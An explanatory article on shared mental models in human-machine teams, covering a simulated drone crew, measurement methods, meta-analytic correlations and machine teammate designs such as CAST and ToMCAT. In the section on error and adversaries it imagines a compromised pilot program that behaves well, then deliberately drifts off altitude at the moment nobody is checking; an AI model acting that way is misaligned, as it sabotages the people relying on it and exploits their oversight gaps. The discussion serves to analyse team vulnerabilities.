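# Shared mental models in human-machine teams, and what happens to them when a teammate is compromised

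## What is a shared mental model?

A shared mental model is the overlap between the mental models that team members hold of their task and of one another. Psychologists introduced the idea in the early 1990s to study how to train teams and to explain why expert teams coordinate smoothly. Researchers now apply it to teams in which one member is a machine.

*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021) describes teams of three that fly a simulated drone and photograph targets on the ground. A navigator plans the route, a photographer takes the pictures and a pilot flies the aircraft. On some teams the pilot was a computer program. For each target the pilot may need an airspeed range, an altitude range and an "effective radius", the distance from the target within which a photograph counts. The photographer cannot get a good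 picture until the aircraft is within both ranges, and climbing or slowing down takes time, so the pilot needs these figures well before the aircraft reaches the radius.

The navigator can send them in one line: "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5". An outsider could understand little of this, but the team knows that it gives, for the next waypoint, a speed between 200 and 500 knots, an altitude between 1,000 and 2,000 feet and a radius of five nautical miles. If the target has no speed limit, the navigator may leave the speed out.

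That line depends on what the teammates expect of each other. The navigator counts on the pilot to read a missing "s" as "no limit" and to start the climb without a second message. The photographer counts on the navigator to have sent the figures and on the pilot to have levelled off in time, so the photographer can concentrate on the camera during the approach. When the pilot is a program, its builders have to make it behave as its teammates expect, and the people have to learn where it falls short. The program in these experiments could not follow a reference across several messages, so the experimenters told participants to put everything about a waypoint in a single message.

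### Mental models, and the part that teammates share

A mental model is a person's lasting, simplified understanding of how something works, which they use to explain and predict it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who described thought in 1943 as working with "small-scale models" of reality. Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory and popularized the term in the early 1980s.

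A mental model is a simplification that leaves out most of the world, and it can be wrong about causes and still be useful. The review borrows an example from Donald Norman, who noticed that people press the clear key on a calculator many more times than they need to. This always works, so they never learn that one press is enough. A mental model also changes slowly, and a person can "run" it to predict what will happen. For example, the photographer can picture the aircraft 500 feet too low two miles out and judge whether it will reach the required altitude in time.

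Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) extended the idea from individuals to teams in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*. According to the 2022 review, their theory holds that team members spend mental effort both on the task and on coordinating with each other. Because the task and the team are different systems, people need different models for them, and the 1993 theory proposed as many as four per person.

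| Model | What it covers | An example from the drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Task model | Procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them | A photograph counts only inside the radius |
| Equipment model | The technical systems and how they work | How long the aircraft takes to climb 1,000 feet |
| Team model | What teammates are like: their tendencies, beliefs and personalities | The pilot program loses track of a reference spread over several messages |
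| Team interaction model | Roles, and who communicates with whom, how and how often | The navigator sends the figures before anyone has to ask |

Later authors often reduce the four models to two. The task model covers what the team has to do and how, including the equipment it uses, and the team model covers what each member knows, does and needs.

A shared mental model consists of agreement between team members, so no single member can have one alone. Some roboticists have used the term for knowledge inside one machine, and *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* objects to that usage. Such a machine may hold a detailed description of its human teammate, but nobody knows whether the two share anything until somebody compares that description with what the human thinks.

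The models also do not have to overlap completely. The photographer needs to know how long a climb takes, but not how to fly. A shared model can also be wrong. If everyone in the crew mistakenly reads altitudes in metres, they agree perfectly but lose their pictures. Researchers therefore score the similarity of models separately from their accuracy.

### From similar models to unprompted help

According to the theory, shared mental models improve teamwork by helping members predict each other. If the navigator and the pilot understand the task in the same way, the same facts lead them to the same view of what should happen next. Each can then work out what the other is about to do and will need, and a member who predicts correctly can act early. For example, the navigator sends the next target's figures while the photographer is still shooting the current one, so the pilot has them when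 the camera is finished and doesn't need to ask. Over a mission, this should lead to smoother coordination and more photographs. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) tie this kind of anticipation above all to action teams, such as medical and military ones, whose members depend heavily on each other and have little time.

Experiments on conversation support the point about talking less. Bibyk and colleagues describe a task in which two people each have a set of cards showing abstract figures, and neither can see the other's set. One tells the other what order to put the cards in. At first, the speaker needs a whole sentence to describe a figure as a person who seems to be ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. After some rounds, "the ice skater" is enough. People who overhear the entire conversation but cannot take part do worse at arranging the cards, so the short label seems to work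 best for those who helped to make it. However, two people naming pictures are in a very different situation from a crew working under time pressure.

On unprompted help, *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) cites observations that teams whose members volunteer information generally outperform teams whose members wait to be asked. This fits the theory, but good teams might also volunteer information for another reason, such as having more skilled members with attention to spare.

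### Awareness, memory and trust

Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now and what is about to happen. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which divides it into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting where they are heading. The photographer sees 2,300 feet on the display, realises that this is too high, and foresees that it will still be too high at the radius. Recognising the problem depends on the photographer's mental model, which will be much the same tomorrow, although the awareness will be out of date within a minute. Even a pilot with an excellent mental model has poor situation awareness if the altimeter is frozen.

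Transactive memory is knowing who knows what. Team members deliberately store different facts and use one another as memory aids, so the pilot does not need to memorise the restrictions for every target as long as the pilot knows that the navigator has them. The members need to share the knowledge of who knows what, which is part of the team model.

Trust is harder to separate from the mental model, because people usually trust what they can predict. Lyons and colleagues use a standard definition of trust as the willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects a good outcome. The mental model contains the expectation, but not the willingness to take a risk based on it. A navigator may confidently predict that the pilot program will mishandle a split message, and therefore refuse to rely on the program. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the teammate is. Here, the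 navigator would rely on the program for single messages and check it on anything else.

Trust also affects which beliefs enter the model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites a 2018 dissertation by Singh for the claim that the more members trust a teammate, the more likely they are to adopt the beliefs that teammate reports. Misplaced trust can therefore introduce errors that remain in the model long after the conversation in which they were reported.

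### Teammate or tool

A human-machine team has at least one person and at least one artificial agent, with distinct roles that depend on each other and a common goal. Much of the literature uses the terms "human-AI team" or "human-autonomy team" instead. The National Academies committee gives the example of an infantry soldier, who may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map but doesn't form a team with them. It also excludes a group of people who report separately to the same officer and receive separate orders. An AI system qualifies as a teammate when its work and its teammates' work depend on each other and it has some autonomy in doing its part. The pilot program qualifies because the photographer depends on it and it flies the aircraft itself.

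Lyons and colleagues draw a less definite boundary, conceding that the line between automation and autonomy depends on the observer. They write that a pilot sets an autopilot much as one chooses a floor in a lift, yet would recoil from a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the pilot can easily verify the autopilot's rigid function, while the drone has to choose for itself when to help. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) goes further and makes teaming conditional on the person perceiving the AI as pursuing goals and making decisions.

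Researchers have used the word "team" very broadly. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teaming. In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI assisted one person, typically by making a recommendation that the person could accept or reject, which many engineers would call decision support.

Some people would drop the term "teammate" altogether. According to the National Academies report, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman fears that it will mislead and disappoint users, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it plain that the person is in control. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, objects in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team* that "partner" anthropomorphises the software. Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist interviewed for Purdue University's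 *Teammate or tool?* (2026), has found signs that the "teammate" label makes people less willing to work with AI agents. The label also doesn't guarantee good results. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

The committee replied to Shneiderman that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, and that teammates need not have equal authority or abilities. It also thought the criteria for a good teammate were a useful target for designers, even though the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of them. Both sides have a point, and they are mostly talking about different things. Shneiderman is worried about what users will believe about a product. The name matters much less for coordination, because the photographer has to predict what the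 pilot program will do whether it is called a teammate or an appliance.

### Error, breakdown and adversary

Suppose the aircraft passes a target at 2,600 feet when the limit was 2,000, and the team fails to get the photograph. The navigator may have typed a 3 instead of a 2. That would be an honest error, since she wants the photograph and understands the task, and a question from the photographer would correct it. Or the altimeter may have stuck, so the pilot program flew to a false reading. A broken component's errors don't depend on what the team expects or is watching, or on how important the target is.

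Or perhaps somebody has taken control of the pilot program. It acknowledges the figures and flies well all morning. Then, seconds before reaching the radius of the one target that matters, it drifts out of the altitude range. The photographer is busy with the camera and has good reason to think the altitude is settled. The team loses the picture as before, but this time whoever controls the program has exploited the team's expectations by timing the fault for when nobody thinks the altitude needs checking.

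A compromised member is a person or machine whose reports or actions an attacker has corrupted, with or without the member's knowledge. If an attacker plants false altitudes in the navigator's target file, for example, she is compromised even though she passes them on in good faith. An adversarial member acts to lower the team's performance, either because an attacker has compromised it or because it has its own aims. According to the National Academies report, attacks on information can be obvious, such as the shutdown of a trusted sensor, or subtle, such as tampering with the data that flow into a system. The crew may take an obvious attack for a breakdown, or a subtle one for an honest mistake.

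The 1993 theory allows for mistakes and broken altimeters, but it assumes that the members have a common goal. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* includes this assumption in its definition of a team, whose members work "cooperatively toward a shared goal". The prediction step also depends on a common goal. The navigator infers the pilot's next move from what the pilot believes about the task, and the inference holds only if the pilot wants the photograph.

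The assumption is complicated even among loyal members. *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, a review of the National Academies report, quotes the committee's remark that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear" and gives as one reason that goals exist at different levels. For example, soldiers on the ground and pilots overhead pursue different immediate aims within one operation.

Experimenters have mostly kept the assumption. Hughes and Habli sorted the 54 experiments in their review by type of task and found no negotiation, because the people and the AI never intentionally held opposing views. Their search covered work published before April 2025 with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, so it could have missed experiments that appeared only under another label, such as "human-autonomy team".

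## How is a shared mental model measured, and does it help human teams?

Mental models can't be observed directly, so to find out whether the navigator and the photographer understand the mission in the same way, a researcher has to get each to describe what they know, put the two accounts into comparable form and score how closely they match. Researchers have done this in many ways, and how much shared models appear to help a team depends partly on the method.

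### Getting the model out of somebody's head

The first step in measuring a shared mental model is called elicitation. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* explains that elicitation produces a researcher's model of the participant's mental model, and the two can differ. The most direct method is to watch or film people working and infer how they reason. This captures a lot of detail, but two observers may interpret the same behaviour differently. Interviews let participants explain themselves, although people don't always describe their own thinking accurately. Surveys fix the questions and possible answers in advance, which makes people easy to compare but excludes answers the researcher didn't foresee. Process tracing uses records of behaviour, such as system logs and eye movements. It doesn't depend on introspection, but a record that a pilot looked at the altimeter doesn't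 show how the pilot interpreted the reading.

Researchers most often measure mental models with conceptual methods, which examine how people relate ideas to one another. Participants may sort cards into groups, or place the crew's actions on a map in the order they should happen. In another common procedure, participants rate how closely related each pair of concepts in a grid is. This is tedious, since 20 concepts make 190 pairs. An algorithm called Pathfinder then turns the ratings into a network, keeping a direct link between two concepts only if no chain of closer links connects them.

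Suppose there are four concepts: altitude, climb time, radius and photograph. The navigator's network links altitude to climb time, climb time to radius, and radius to photograph, because the aircraft has to finish climbing before it reaches the radius, where the picture counts. The photographer's network links climb time to altitude, altitude to photograph, and photograph to radius. Each concept's score is the number of neighbours it has in both networks divided by the number it has in either, and the Pathfinder similarity score, C, is the average of these scores. Altitude has one neighbour in the navigator's network (climb time) and two in the photographer's (climb time and photograph), so it scores one half. The other three concepts also score one half, so C is 0.5.

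Both would probably say on a questionnaire that climb time and the radius are important. The networks show that the photographer hasn't connected climb time to the radius, and so may not see why the altitude figure has to arrive early.

With all of these methods, researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. Asking can also change the answer. For example, according to the 2022 review, asking an operator how trustworthy an AI is may make the operator more sceptical of it. Some experimenters have not measured shared models at all. In a 1999 study, Bolstad and Endsley treated shared displays as shared task models, and assumed that reading teammates' job descriptions produced shared team models. If teams with a shared display do better, the display may have helped them for some reason other than a shared model.

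### Agreement and accuracy

*Shared mental models* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen, 2011) defines sharing by the questions that two models can be used to answer and the extent to which the answers agree. This definition fits most of these methods. For the drone crew, the questions might include "Does a missing 's' mean that there is no speed limit?" and "Who checks the altitude on the approach?" The answers can be whole sentences if there is a sound way to tell whether two of them are equivalent.

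On this definition, two people share a model only with respect to some set of questions. A crew may agree about every altitude limit but disagree about who should speak up when something looks wrong. The definition doesn't depend on how the knowledge is stored, so it also works for teams that include a machine.

Other things besides agreement are worth scoring. The review describes six measures, drawing mainly on work that the psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues published in 2000.

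| Measure | What the researcher scores | An example from the drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How many answers, or links between concepts, two members have in common | The navigator and the photographer give the same climb time |
| Accuracy | Each member's answers against a correct or expert answer, averaged over the team | The climb time they give is the real one |
| Accuracy on one's own role ("heterogeneous accuracy") | Each member's answers about their own job | The photographer knows the camera settings |
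| Accuracy on others' roles ("inter-positional accuracy") | Each member's answers about teammates' jobs | The photographer knows which figures the navigator has to send |
| Distribution of knowledge | Whether at least one member knows each important fact | Somebody knows the altitude limit for every target |
| Perceived mutual understanding | How far members believe that they think alike | The navigator feels sure that the pilot reads her messages as she means them |

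The two role measures exist because nobody on a specialised team needs to know everything. Cooke found, in teams including avionics troubleshooters and undergraduates, that members often became more accurate about each other's roles over time, and that performance rose along with this accuracy. Other projects have their own scores, such as the quality and coverage scores of DASH, a computer simulation described in a later section.

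Similarity and accuracy can move in opposite directions. For example, two crew members, A and B, answer ten yes/no questions about a mission. A gets questions 9 and 10 wrong, and B gets 8 and 10 wrong, so each is 80% accurate. They disagree only on questions 8 and 9, so their similarity is also 80%. A teammate then persuades both of them of false answers to questions 7, 8 and 9. Both now get questions 7 to 10 wrong, so their accuracy falls to 60%, but they agree on all ten questions, so their similarity rises to 100%.

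The distribution of knowledge has worsened even more. At the start, at least one of them knew the right answer to nine of the ten questions, and now that is true of only six. A and B have also lost a warning sign, because a conversation about question 8 would no longer reveal a disagreement and give them a reason to check. A researcher who scored only similarity would report that the team had improved, and A and B might well feel that they understood each other better.

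Researchers disagree about whether accuracy belongs in the concept of a shared mental model. Jonker and colleagues leave it out because one can measure a member's accuracy without comparing teammates. This makes sense for conventions such as which side to pass on in a corridor, where either side works as long as everyone chooses the same one. But a crew can agree on how long an aircraft will take to climb and still be wrong. Researchers who study tasks with right and wrong answers therefore have good reason to report both agreement and accuracy.

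### What studies of human teams found

Three early studies of military tasks, two simulated and one in the field, shaped the evidence. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of students fly missions in a combat flight simulator, and found that pairs with more similar task and team models performed better. The relationship was weak, however. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, include one study that matches this one in size and method, and its correlations are 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

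Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) used simulated tank battles and varied the leaders' briefings and the teams' training in how to interact. They measured mental models by asking members how the team should sequence its actions, and teams with more accurate models were more effective. Lim and Klein (2006) studied 71 military combat teams outside the laboratory. Similarity of task models, similarity of team models, and accuracy all predicted performance, which Lim and Klein measured by ratings rather than a count of targets hit. According to the review, however, Webber and colleagues (2000) found only a marginally significant effect of accuracy.

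Single studies of this size give imprecise estimates, so pooled results are more useful. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies with 3,738 teams and roughly 18,000 people. The table below shows their average correlations, which they adjusted upwards because imperfect measurement makes relationships look weaker than they are. It includes transactive memory, or knowing who knows what, for comparison. "Team process" means what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up.

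| | Team process | Performance, all measures | Performance, objective measures | Performance, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Transactive memory | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.30 between similarity and performance is moderate. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 teams with above-average similarity would also perform above average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Unpublished null results probably don't explain the correlation, since it would take about 140 missing studies with no effect to pull the average down to 0.05. But the correlation varies a lot between settings. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that the middle 80% of true correlations run from 0.05, where similarity barely matters, to 0.54, where it matters a good deal.

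The correlations are higher when someone rates the team's performance than when researchers count its results. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected this, partly because raters may reward a team for working in harmony as well as for what it achieves. The correlations in the objective column are therefore a safer guide to whether a shared mental model will help the drone crew bring back more photographs.

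In a separate analysis of 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared measurement methods and found that similarity predicted team process only if the method captured how people organise their knowledge. The correlation was 0.31 for Pathfinder networks and 0.17 for concept maps and card sorting, but −0.05 for questionnaires and rating scales. The method made much less difference for performance, where the correlation was slightly higher for questionnaires (0.39) than for Pathfinder (0.31).

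Organised knowledge plausibly matters for process. The photographer who hasn't connected climb time with the radius knows the same facts as the navigator but won't prompt her early for the altitude. However, the Pathfinder figure for process comes from only three studies and 116 teams, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods.

In their larger analysis, the correlation between mental models and performance was 0.25 in action teams, such as combat crews, 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams. This is surprising because, in theory, similar and accurate models should matter most in action teams. The results for team process did fit the theory, with a correlation of 0.33 in action teams and 0.15 in decision-making teams. Perhaps performance depends more on luck, equipment and physical skill in action teams than in other teams.

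Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, added newer studies and concluded that the 2010 results still hold overall. However, the ranking in the last table has partly reversed. Transactive memory is still more strongly related to team process, but similar and accurate models are now more strongly related to performance. These averages are a poor basis for telling a team to work on one and neglect the other. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, treat the basic link as well supported and examine the conditions that strengthen or weaken it.

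One likely condition is how far the members can divide up the work. *Shared mental models and task decomposition* (2022) argues that when members see a task as divisible, they don't all need similar models, and that unnecessary overlap can overload them with information. If the photographer had to learn every detail of route planning, she would have less attention for the camera. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* that some components of a team's model matter more to performance than others, depending on the circumstances. Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk accordingly propose criteria for how much a team should share, what it should share and among whom. A single similarity score for the whole team doesn't make these distinctions. The crew could lose as many points for disagreeing about lens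 settings, which only one of them needs to understand, as it gains for agreeing about the radius.

### What a correlation leaves open

Most of these figures don't show that sharing a model makes a team better, because success may also produce agreement. After a good mission, a crew talks about what worked and agrees to do it again, while a crew that keeps failing has no obvious approach to agree on. *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* (Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard model of teamwork in which results affect later strategies and how members think and feel about one another. If researchers measure mental models and performance at about the same time, they can't tell which came first.

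Ability is another possible explanation. Capable and experienced people learn the task well, and people who have learned the right answers tend to agree. If two teammates each answer nine out of ten yes/no questions correctly, they must agree on at least eight. Part of the correlation between similarity and performance could therefore come from accuracy or from skill. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus report separate averages for similarity and accuracy, but those averages can't show what similarity adds among equally accurate teams.

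Experiments such as the tank study provide better evidence, because the researchers decide who gets which briefing. But a briefing may also teach tactics or raise confidence, and either could explain why a team performs better. Studies outside the laboratory may also overstate the relationship. In DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, transactive memory correlated with team process at 0.78 in studies without an experimental design and at 0.49 in experiments. This evidence is only suggestive here, because it concerns transactive memory rather than similar models.

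A cleaner test would vary similarity while holding skill and accuracy constant. An experimenter could invent two message codes that work equally well, then teach everyone on some teams the same code and split the members of other teams between the two. The split teams would surely struggle at first, but that predictable result wouldn't show whether similarity matters for richer knowledge, such as what to do when a target moves.

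DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus included only studies of teams with a common goal, so the evidence on similarity comes from groups in which everybody was supposed to be trying to succeed. Even better statistical analysis of these studies would not show whether similarity helps or hurts when one member is feeding the others false answers.

### Matching heads or working together

Nancy Cooke, whose measures appear in the first table, went on to develop a rival account. The theory of interactive team cognition, which she and her colleagues set out in 2013, holds that team cognition is the members' communication and coordination, and that comparing what each member knows misses it. For example, two crews could give identical survey answers before take-off, but one navigator might send the altitude two minutes before the aircraft reaches the radius and the other only ten seconds before. The crews would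 have the same survey scores, although only the first would get the photograph.

Cooke had earlier suggested a compromise, questioning the team as a group. Members would fill in one questionnaire or draw one concept map together, so that the personalities, leadership and habits of speech that shape their work would also shape their answers. The review found very little research that used this approach.

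Researchers who follow the interactive theory study how teammates exchange information. The drone task suits them because the crew communicates by text, with a time stamp on every message. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) describes the ideal sequence for each target. The navigator gives the pilot the information, the pilot and the photographer negotiate altitude and airspeed, and the photographer reports whether the picture was good. Observers can rate whether the right people exchanged the right information in the right order and in time. The experimenters also introduce "roadblocks", or unexpected problems, and record whether the team overcomes each one.

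The same paper uses a more mathematical measure that ignores what the messages say and looks only at their timing. Imagine a square grid with the minutes of the mission along both sides. The researcher puts a dot wherever the pattern of messages at one moment repeats the pattern at another. An isolated dot could be a coincidence, but if a whole sequence of exchanges recurs, the dots line up along a diagonal. The share of dots that fall on such diagonals is the team's determinism:

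determinism = dots on diagonal lines ÷ all dots

If 80 out of 100 dots lie on diagonals, determinism is 80%. A team whose messages never repeat a sequence scores 0%, and one that repeats itself perfectly scores 100%. Determinism measures how regular the coordination is, and more regular coordination isn't necessarily better. A crew that goes through the same exchange at every target will score very high, even if it should have done something different at one of them.

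Interaction measures don't require team members to stop flying and rate 190 pairs of concepts, and they show changes from minute to minute. However, Hidalgo and colleagues reviewed 110 articles on measuring and manipulating teamwork and found that communication data were plentiful and informative but hard to analyse without clear theory to guide the interpretation. Methods for measuring coordination in real time were still limited in practice.

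Defenders of mental models can reasonably object that Cooke's theory struggles to explain coordination without talk. When the navigator leaves out the speed and the pilot correctly takes this to mean "no limit", the message log contains nothing about speed. Supporters of Cooke's theory can fairly answer that the pilot's actions are part of the interaction too, but explaining why the pilot acted that way still requires the knowledge that both of them already had.

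The statistics offer the defender some support. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, writing before the 2013 statement of the theory, tested whether cognition helps explain a team's performance once its behaviour is known. Team behaviour and cohesion together accounted for 11.6% of the differences in performance, and adding cognition raised the figure to 18.4%. If team cognition were nothing more than interaction, one would expect a smaller gain. The test isn't decisive, because "cognition" here included transactive memory as well as shared models, and the measures of behaviour covered things like planning and coordination, not the detailed timing that Cooke's group records. Better measures of interaction might have left less for cognition to explain.

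The two accounts can also be combined. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote earlier theorists who held that repeated interaction forms shared structures, which then guide later interaction. The drone crew, for example, learned its one-line message by using it, and now talks less because everyone knows it. On this view, it makes sense to measure both what members know and how they work together.

Using both kinds of measure could still miss the problem in the ten-question example. After the false answers have spread, A and B have identical models and no reason to argue, so they may communicate more smoothly than before. Only a comparison with the right answers would reveal the problem, and a crew in flight usually doesn't have those answers.

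## How can a machine build and update a model that it shares with people?

In a human-machine team, the machine has to maintain a model of the people, and the people have to maintain a model of the machine. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* treats this two-way relationship as the main difference between human-machine teams and all-human teams in the study of shared models.

The machine's model of the person can be good while the person's model of the machine is missing, or the reverse. Suppose the pilot program's model includes the photographer's need for a settled altitude before the radius, and the program always provides one. If she doesn't know this, she will keep looking up from the camera to check. If instead she knows exactly how the program flies but it has no model of what she needs, she has to do all the anticipating herself. Prada, Homan and van Kleef (2024),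 in *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams*, ask that people be able to fit artificial agents into their own mental models of teamwork. In preliminary results from Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, users scored higher when user and AI each had a model of the other than when neither did.

People learn about a machine from training and from working with it. A machine gets much of its model from its designers, who may write it by hand, and the rest from watching people, listening to them and drawing inferences.

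### Writing the model down

The most direct approach is to give the machine an explicit list of facts and rules about the team. Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams proposed a detailed framework of this kind for robots in 2017. It stores knowledge as five groups of logical statements.

| Group | An example from a rescue team |
|---|---|
| What members can do and perceive, and what they tend to do | This medic can assess a victim's injuries |
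| What members currently believe, intend and feel | This medic is overloaded |
| Rules and obligations | A plan from a superior must be adopted unless it conflicts with a common goal |
| Activities and equipment | A stretcher can carry a victim out of danger |
| Roles | A searcher needs a map, searches an area and reports the results |

Update rules then add statements as events happen. If a robot sees a medic in a corridor, it records that she is there. If she accepts a goal that the robot proposed, both of them believe that she has that goal. A robot also believes any report it hears from a teammate, because the framework assumes that team members are truthful. This last rule makes updating fast, but it means the robot believes false reports too.

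The robot also estimates things that a busy person wouldn't stop to report. If sensors show that the medic's heart rate has become less variable and that she is speaking faster, the robot raises its estimate of her workload. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the robot can take over one of her smaller jobs, such as sending status reports to the team leader.

Scheutz and his colleagues illustrate the benefit of a team model with an imagined emergency at a contaminated football stadium. A robot finds a victim it can't treat and calls the nearest medic. Without the model, it waits for her to ask about supplies and then contacts other robots until it finds some. With the model, it already knows that a second robot has the supplies, that the treatment takes ten minutes and that the medic is wearing heavy protective clothing. It arranges a delivery so that she doesn't have to carry anything,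 and plans its own next task for those ten minutes. The scenario doesn't test the framework. The designers had built parts of it into robots but had not yet combined them.

Robots are easier to update than people because they can all use a single store of knowledge. When a room collapses, one new entry updates every robot, whereas somebody has to tell each person. The store still needs a rule for reports that contradict each other. One option is to keep the most recent report, which fails if that report is wrong. Another is to delete both and treat the matter as unknown, which can discard a fact the team needs.

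On the human side, the framework has a larger gap, which is that it has no step for checking the robot's record of what people know. The robot may record that the medic knows about the collapsed room when in fact her radio was off. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* therefore objects to calling such a model shared. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues later implemented the framework in robots that worked with people in a virtual task. According to the review, they also did not measure the people's mental models, so their results concern a model shared among the robots.

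### Deciding what a teammate needs to hear

A machine that has the team's plan can work out what each teammate will need to know and offer it before being asked. *On Modeling and Simulating Agent Teamwork in CAST* (Yen, Fan and colleagues, 2003) describes a system built to do this, called Collaborative Agents for Simulating Teamwork (CAST). Each agent's shared model consists of a written description of the team's plans and roles, a record of who is responsible for what, and a set of beliefs about the world.

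A CAST agent expects a teammate to need a piece of information if the teammate intends to do something that can't be done without it, or if a team goal will fail unless the teammate has it. For example, a fighter aircraft needs to know an enemy's position to shoot, while a bomber needs to know it to survive. The agent finds the first kind of need by looking up which actions come next in the plan, who will do them and what they require.

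Telling everyone everything would be expensive, so the agent compares the value of speaking with the value of silence. Let *p* be the probability that the teammate needs the fact and *q* the probability that she doesn't already have it. *U* is the fact's value to the team. Sending a message costs *C*c, and a useless message costs a further *C*m. If she needs the fact, lacks it and hears nothing, the team loses *C*n. Then:

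value of speaking = *U* − *C*m(1 − *pq*) − *C*c

value of silence = −*C*n*pq*

Suppose a machine is deciding whether to tell a rescuer that a door is blocked. She certainly needs to know, so *p* is 1. Say the fact is worth 2 points, and the machine loses 1 point for sending a message, 4 for a useless interruption and 3 for a harmful silence. Speaking is then worth 4*q* − 3 and silence −3*q*, where *q* is the probability that she doesn't know. The machine should speak if *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

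Oddly, the formula counts the full value of the fact as a benefit to the team even when the message is useless. If *U* is greater than the two costs of speaking combined, the agent will always speak, however sure it is that the teammate already knows. It would make more sense to count the value only when she needs the fact and doesn't already know it.

The agent estimates the probabilities from the shared model. If the plan names the person who will act, *p* is 0 or 1. If any of four members might do the job, *p* is one quarter for each. The agent lowers *q* if the teammate could have seen the fact herself or is already doing something that requires it. A teammate can also reject a message because she has contrary information or doesn't need the message. If she doesn't need it, the sender learns that its model of her was wrong and can correct the model before the next message.

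Yen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated battle with no people in it. Scouts could see but not shoot, fighters could shoot but not see, and bombers had to reach an enemy base that could detect nearby radio messages. In one version, scouts always warned the nearest bomber about an enemy, and in the other they weighed the drawbacks first. Each version ran 50 missions at each of five detection ranges. Both kinds of team failed most of their missions, but those that weighed the drawbacks completed 42 of 250, compared with 22 for those that always warned. In *R-CAST*, Fan and Yen later evaluated a successor as a teammate and decision aid for human command teams.

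### Inferring what a teammate believes

CAST's rule works well only if CAST accurately estimates what the teammate knows. People rarely state their beliefs, but they act on them, so a machine can infer the beliefs from the actions.

Take the rescuer and the blocked door again. The machine thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she knows about it, perhaps because a warning went out on the radio. A rescuer who knows would walk to that door with a probability of only 0.1, and one who doesn't know would do so with a probability of 0.8. The machine then sees her walking towards it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she knows:

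(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.23

Out of 100 rescuers in this position, 70 would know that the door is blocked, and 7 of them would walk to it anyway. Of the 30 who would not know, 24 would walk to it. So 24 of the 31 who would walk there would not know that it is blocked. Before she moved, the probability that she didn't know was 30%, below the 43% threshold, so the machine kept quiet. Now it is 77%, so the machine speaks up.

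The result depends heavily on how the machine expects her to behave. If she is carrying a hammer and her job is to clear blocked doors, she might walk to a blocked door she knows about with a probability of 0.7. The same calculation then gives 0.67, so the machine learns almost nothing from her walk and stays silent. If the machine is wrong about her role, it will also misjudge what she knows.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to real players. Teams of three searched for victims in a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft. Players could leave numbered blocks near rooms as messages to each other. For two players, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's instructions swapped the two meanings, and nobody was told that the instructions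 might differ. A program called ToMCAT observed the players and had to work out which one had the swapped version.

ToMCAT keeps separate variables for each player's original instructions and for the team's convention about what the blocks mean, because a player may follow the convention even when it conflicts with her instructions. Every second, the program updates its estimate of whether each player has recently noticed a victim, based on what was on her screen. When she places a block, it calculates how likely that choice would be under each combination of instructions and convention, and adjusts all the probabilities. In one mission, player 1 placed block 2 near a victim, as the majority's instructions required. ToMCAT first attributed this to the team's convention, and its estimate of the player's instructions moved in the wrong direction. It corrected the estimate after she placed more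 blocks in the same way.

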